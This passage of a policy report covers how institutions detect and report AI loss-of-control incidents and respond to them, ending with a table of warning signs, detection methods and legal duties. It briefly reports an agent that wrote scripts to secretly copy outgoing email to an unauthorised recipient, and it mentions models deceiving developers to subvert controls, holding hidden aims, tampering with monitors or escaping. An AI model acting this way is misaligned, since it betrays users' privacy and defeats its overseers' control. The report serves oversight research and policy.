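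The US agencies' voluntary practices go further than these laws by asking companies to share "near-misses" with the government. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes these as events that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. An OpenAI case disclosed on 18 November seems to fit. An agent wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. Nobody was harmed, but other developers would want to know about it. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* argues that countries need a common record of such cases and do not have one.

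*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) instead criticises the practices for leaving the victims of such incidents dangerously exposed. A victim often has the strongest reason to act quickly. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access a week before OpenAI realised whose they were.

### Does anyone have to measure human control?

None of these incident rules requires an institution to measure how much its people still decide. Adding more incidents to the list would not easily fix this. The US definition of a control incident, for example, requires significant *uninstructed* actions by an AI agent, but in the delegation pathway people instruct the system at every step. An agency could therefore lose all practical control of its decisions without having anything to report.

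The EU AI Act comes closest to covering this. Its Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, including some used in hiring, public benefits and critical infrastructure, so that people can oversee, override and stop them. These duties do not apply before December 2027. They also concern whether people are able to intervene, so an agency could meet them without knowing whether its staff ever caught an error.

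Financial regulation offers a more promising precedent. Gomez and colleagues note that the Bank of England requires firms to decide how much disruption to their services would be intolerable. A regulator could extend this to AI by asking firms how long they could serve their customers with the AI switched off, then having them run an exercise to prove it.

Military use is one of the larger gaps in monitoring. Gomez and colleagues tested their reporting framework on ten incidents, and it discarded one involving AI targeting because AI regulations often exclude military systems. Yet targeting has produced some of the clearest documented cases of officers approving an AI's decisions without examining them.

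The White House accord of September 2026 does not close these gaps. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. The pledges are voluntary and cover AI companies and their models, whereas delegation happens mostly in the institutions that use those models.

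### Knowing when to call an emergency

A detected problem can still go unanswered if nobody knows who should act. In July 2025, Somani and colleagues found no consensus on the best warning signs of lost control and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They warned that containment might fail if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone noticed. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe two exercises in which the Institute for Security and Technology simulated such an incident and found that participants understood the consequences poorly.

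OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that it had response plans for AI safety incidents, thresholds for escalating them and staff on call. The institute found no information about a comparable reporting framework at Google DeepMind. Despite OpenAI's plans, its staff let the test continue in June 2026, which suggests that a threshold helps only if it comes with a specific instruction for the person on call. "Stop the run if any agent reaches the internet" is such an instruction, whereas "escalate serious incidents" leaves the hard judgement to someone who may be tired and working alone.

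The October guidance recommends drills, severity scores and shutdown policies that cover agent misbehaviour and monitors going offline or being tampered with. It also recommends that companies restart after a shutdown only once they have checked their monitors and containment and senior leaders are satisfied with the risk. China began official planning earlier. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes guidance on generative AI emergencies that a Chinese standards committee drafted in 2024 and issued in September 2025.

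Besides these ways to shorten the time people need to respond, there are ways to lengthen the time they have. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly from cases in which it would be impossible. A response plan can help in the first kind of case, but he argues that the second requires societies to invest beforehand in restricting what an AI could attack. For example, if a power station's controls are not connected to any network, an AI that escapes may still be unable to cut off the electricity days later. When a company delegates work to an AI, keeping its engineers in practice similarly extends the time in which it can recover.

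### Signs, instruments and duties

The delays below measure the time from when a sign first appears to when someone could know about it, and most are estimates. The duties are those in force or promised in December 2026 under the laws and agreements described above.

| Sign | Pathway | Instrument | Delay in detecting it | Existing duty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A new model would push people out of decisions | Delegation | Agency audit | None, if the audit comes before release | None; RAND was still developing the audits in June |
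| People can no longer settle decisions without AI | Delegation | Repeated measurement of who decides | Up to 18 months for yearly figures | None |
| Staff approve the AI's decisions without checking | Delegation | Planted-error tests | Days to weeks if tests are frequent | None; EU rules on human oversight start in December 2027 at the earliest |
| An institution cannot work without AI | Delegation | Exercises without AI | Up to three months if quarterly | None specific to AI; the Bank of England's rules on disruption cover part of the problem |
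| An agent acts outside its task | Seizure | Activity records, monitors and decoys | Seconds to weeks | Voluntary US practices; legal duties mostly begin with harm |
| An agent has unexplained access or copies of itself | Seizure | Inventories of access and computing | The time between searches | Voluntary US practices; California's rule on stolen weights applies only after harm |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert controls | Seizure | Monitors, then incident reports | Unknown; the developer has to notice first | Report in California within 15 days of discovery |
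| A model has hidden aims | Seizure | Outside evaluators and audits | Months, if they find the aims at all | Voluntary company commitments and the White House accord |
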